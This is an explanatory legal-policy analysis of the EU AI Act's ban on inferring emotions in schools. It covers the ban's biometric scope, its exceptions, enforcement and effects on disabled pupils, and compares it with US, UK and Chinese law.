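A school can prevent some of these harms by changing how teachers respond to flags, but the European Union also bans some detectors. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that put these systems on the European market and to schools that use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among nine banned practices, in effect since February 2025.

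The article is a single sentence, so schools have to look for the details in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

### Emotions, bodies and schools

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a company can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". A program infers an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only reports a smile. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because the Act treats them as physical states.

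Attention is a harder case because it is missing from the Act's list of examples, which includes happiness, anger and shame, and many people wouldn't call it an emotion. But the Commission says schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further in *Prohibited practices*, giving as its example any AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

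The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. This limit isn't in the article that sets out the ban, but comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data here means data about a person's body or characteristic ways of moving, such as their face, voice, heartbeat, brain activity, eye movements or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers frustration from how a pupil types, but not software that infers it from what the pupil writes.

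This boundary could move, depending on how courts define biometric data. European data protection law counts data as biometric only if it can identify someone, but the AI Act's own definition doesn't include that condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points to another passage of the Act, which ties the term to its meaning in data protection law. If a court followed that passage, the ban might not cover a camera whose images were too coarse to identify anyone.

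The ban covers public and private institutions for learners of any age, online or in person, including their admissions. An adult may choose to use a language app that infers her emotions, but a school may not require it. Trainee actors and teachers may practise with emotion recognition in role play if the results can't affect their assessment.

A university may track a student's eyes during an online exam to check whether she is looking at unauthorised material, but it may not use the same recording to infer that she is anxious. In *Teaching without emotions*, the data protection lawyer Kupiec would extend the ban to tools that infer an intention to cheat. The ban's text mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unsettled whether the ban also covers intentions, but the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does. For a student whose eyes move involuntarily, the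 permitted eye tracking may be more dangerous than the banned inference about emotions, because it can lead to an accusation of cheating.

The Commission wants regulators to interpret both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a medical device with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the device meets European requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. A school has to show that it needs the system and that nothing less intrusive would work. It must limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and it can't use the data for anything else. Monitoring pupils' general well-being, motivation or stress doesn't qualify, and neither does screening them for depression.

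The Commission allows emotion recognition that assists autistic students or makes lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students. According to a footnote, such systems could help these students understand other people's emotions. The camera would then point at classmates, who have no medical need for it, and a wrong label could mislead the pupil the system was meant to help. The Commission gives no school example of an aid that instead reads the autistic pupil's own state.

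### Enforcement and fines

Enforcement began 18 months after the ban. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*. For larger companies, the percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Each country decides how far regulators may fine public bodies such as state schools.

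By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have published a decision against a school or its supplier under the emotion ban. The nearest precedent is from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates. Pupils are vulnerable for the same reason. The authority applied data protection law, so the case doesn't show how the ban's wording would be interpreted, but it does show that regulators already had some power over emotion detectors.

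### The rule applied to four systems

| System in a European school | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that scores attention | Banned | A court might decide that attention isn't an emotion |
| Log-based boredom detector | Allowed | The detector might use typing rhythm, or a court might drop the biometric limit |
| Chatbot that reads mood from text | Allowed | The chatbot might also infer mood from voice or face |
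| Wristband that warns an autistic pupil of overload | Unclear | It depends on whether overload is an emotion, and on the medical or safety need |

A company might try to avoid the ban by having its camera report only a count of raised heads, as Nanjing University's system did, because detecting a visible movement isn't in itself emotion recognition. But Kupiec argues that regulators should look at how a school relies on a system. If staff treat the count as a measure of attention, the school is arguably using the system for a banned purpose.

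Reporting only a class average may not exempt a system from the ban either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that scans individual concert-goers to judge the audience's mood counts as emotion recognition. The Vietnamese system that labels up to 50 faces and then estimates the class's engagement works in much the same way. The ban wouldn't cover a microphone that measured only the general noise in a room, because it would not infer any one person's emotion.

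The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, so a detector that infers a pupil's boredom from logged errors, hints and pauses is allowed. The detector's legal position is uncertain, though, because typing rhythm is biometric and the Commission hasn't explained whether the length of a pupil's pauses between answers could be too. The Court could also reject the biometric limit, since it isn't in the article.

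The chatbot is more likely to be allowed, because the Commission expressly says the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. MathBuddy, the tutor that read both messages and faces, could keep its text detector in a European school but not its face detector. Other law may restrict who sees the results. Chiappe (2026), in *Spanish data protection agency bans teachers from checking pupils' mobile phones*, reports that the agency has also barred teachers from checking pupils' conversations with AI. Sending teachers a mood report based on those conversations might raise similar objections.

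The wristband is the hardest of the four to classify. If it reports only a raised heart rate, it infers no emotion, but the word "overload" covers distress as well as a physical reaction to noise and light. The ban wouldn't apply if a regulator treated overload as a physical state, like pain, but the school would need an exception if the regulator treated it as an emotion.

If the pupil injures herself when overloaded, the safety exception could realistically apply. The danger is to her health, only she wears the band, and an expert can explain in writing why she needs it. If she becomes very upset but isn't in danger, the school would probably need a certified medical device.

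Giving the pupil sole control of a device doesn't always remove the school's legal risk. The European Commission's 2026 draft classifies a smartwatch that infers mood as an emotion recognition system even if only the wearer sees the result. But the Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for personal purposes, so a pupil who wears her own watch isn't breaking the ban. The school takes on a legal risk if it supplies the watch or requires her to wear it.

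### Weak science or unequal power?

Recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, criticises emotion recognition for "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These shortcomings match the three criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to judge the evidence on reading emotions from faces, in a review that the European Commission cites in its guidelines. The recital also refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education.

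Some commentators think the ban depends too heavily on the technology's flaws, since the justification could disappear if companies fixed them. Kupiec answers that the main reason for the ban is the power institutions have over students, which would remain even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

The scope of the ban mostly supports Kupiec. A call centre may still use emotion recognition on its customers, although the science is no better there than in a school. Lawmakers banned it where people can't easily refuse. But unequal power doesn't fully explain the scope, because a school has the same power over a pupil when it infers boredom from her clicks, which the ban doesn't cover, as when it infers boredom from her face. Lawmakers seem to have been most worried about powerful institutions using unreliable tools to read people's bodies.

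The ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate detector, because the article has no accuracy threshold or expiry date. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to lift it. They keep the list of bans under review, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, recently added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, but left the emotion ban in place. Companies with much better detectors could still ask for a change by arguing that the recital's scientific criticisms no longer apply. Lawmakers who want the ban to last would do well to state the argument from power more fully.

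### The errors it leaves alone

The ban does not protect a pupil who answers using a switch if a mathematics program flags them as bored during every long pause, because the program relies on a log of responses rather than biometric data. A ban limited to biometric data is fairly easy for regulators to apply, but whether a system uses such data is a poor guide to harm, since a wrong flag can damage a pupil's reputation whether it came from a camera or a log.

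Defenders of the Act can point to its second tier of rules, for systems it permits but classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must meet accuracy standards, manage risks and allow for human oversight. Software that helps decide grades or special education placements belongs in this tier. But the European Commission's draft leaves out learning analytics that track engagement for teachers. It also leaves out learning companions for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD if schools don't use them for grading. Software that labels a pupil as bored would therefore probably not be covered by the high-risk rules if it only changes a teacher's opinion of the pupil.

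The draft has a more worrying exemption for exams. A supervisor may notice that a student keeps looking away from the screen and ask an AI system whether the behaviour matches known patterns of cheating. The Commission thinks this tool can avoid the high-risk rules because it only checks a judgement that a person has already made. But the student may have an innocent reason for looking away, such as partial sight. If the supervisor and the software judge students by the same idea of normal behaviour, the software will tend to confirm the supervisor's mistake.

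The high-risk rules are also late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for fields including education and biometrics. They start in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the existing bans still apply. A school can therefore use a wristband under the safety exception before its maker has to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

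Data protection law closes part of this gap, because it covers data about clicks as well as faces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose and lets people ask for corrections. Kupiec thinks emotion inference can hardly meet the accuracy requirement, even where the AI Act permits it, because nobody can check a label such as "frustrated" against what the pupil felt. This is a good argument against storing "bored" as a fact in a pupil's file, but it goes too far for a wristband that predicts self-injury, because staff can see whether the injury follows.

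If a program estimates a 60% chance that a student is bored, the school can defend its record as accurate only if everyone who reads the record understands that it is an estimate. Hanwang's focus scores did not look like estimates because they were given to two decimal places.

The European Union's Omnibus also lets makers and users of permitted AI outside the high-risk tier process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company could therefore test its boredom detector on pupils who use switches, but it is not required to. Requiring companies to run such tests and publish the false alarm and miss rates would be better than extending the ban to all inference from logs. Such a ban could also remove useful hints for pupils who are stuck.

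### The aids it may block

A company that makes distress sensors for a small number of pupils may not be able to afford medical certification, and a cautious school may refuse even a lawful device because the rules are unclear. Either could leave pupils whose distress other people miss without a device that might help them.

But many aids don't need to infer an emotion. A wristband that simply vibrates when the wearer's pulse is high would probably fall outside the ban. If a pupil can't act on that signal and is at risk of injuring herself, the safety exception may cover a device that alerts someone else.

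The ban is most likely to fail pupils who are often distressed, can't tell anyone, and aren't in physical danger. The Commission could help them without changing the law. It could add an example to its guidelines of a wristband that monitors its wearer for distress, and state what evidence a school needs before using one.

The ban may also hinder research. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Europe's data protection authorities had recommended exceptions for health or research purposes, but the ban has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The Act separately exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but this may not cover a university testing a commercial detector during lessons. It would be safer to record the lessons with consent and run the software later in a laboratory, so that no teacher saw its output.

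### The United States

No federal law in the United States specifically bans emotion inference in schools, so disabled pupils must rely on general discrimination law. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers schools that receive federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers public schools. Both require reasonable changes for disabled pupils. Title II regulations also forbid criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. A school that used attention scores to choose pupils for an advanced class could break that rule.

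In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court made these laws easier to use by unanimously rejecting some lower courts' requirement that pupils prove a school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgement. A pupil with ADHD could also ask for a support plan under which teachers disregard her attention score. But she first has to know that the score exists, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

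A pupil has less protection if a camera misreads her because of her skin tone. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, and unequal error rates are usually unintentional. Federal agencies could still act against unequal effects, but the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on such effects in December 2025.

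New York State banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the law covers technology that identifies people. Software that scores students' expressions without identifying them might therefore be legal there, although Europe bans it.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent ban. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in October 2022 about technologies that analyse emotions. Deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The regulator included systems that infer emotions among the emerging risks it planned to examine in its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics.

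In its best-known action against a school, the UK Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex in July 2024 for introducing facial recognition to identify pupils paying for lunch without first assessing the risks. A school that introduced an emotion detector without that assessment would probably face at least as much criticism, because the scientific basis for emotion detection is weaker.

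In England, Scotland and Wales, the Equality Act 2010 also protects disabled pupils from unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from their disability, unless the school can justify it. This protection is well suited to many cases in which software wrongly flags a pupil's behaviour. If a teacher punishes an autistic pupil because software flagged her rocking, the pupil doesn't have to show that the school treated a non-autistic pupil who rocked any better. But the school has a defence if it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that she was disabled. The protection is therefore weakest for pupils who mask or have no diagnosis.

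### China

China regulates classroom detectors mainly through consent and data protection. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classifies biometric data and all personal data about children under 14 as sensitive, and it requires parental consent to use these children's data. Consent is a weak safeguard when parents fear that refusing will count against their child.

China's rules on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025, require organisations to give people who don't want to use their faces another way to confirm their identity. But the rules define facial recognition as a way to identify individuals, so they probably don't cover a camera that counts raised heads without recognising anyone. Nanjing University stopped counting raised heads after public criticism, and no regulator is known to have ordered it to.

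In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots and other AI services that imitate human personalities. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme distress. Such a check could protect a pupil who says plainly that she is desperate, but it could miss an autistic pupil who writes in a flat tone or can't name what she feels.
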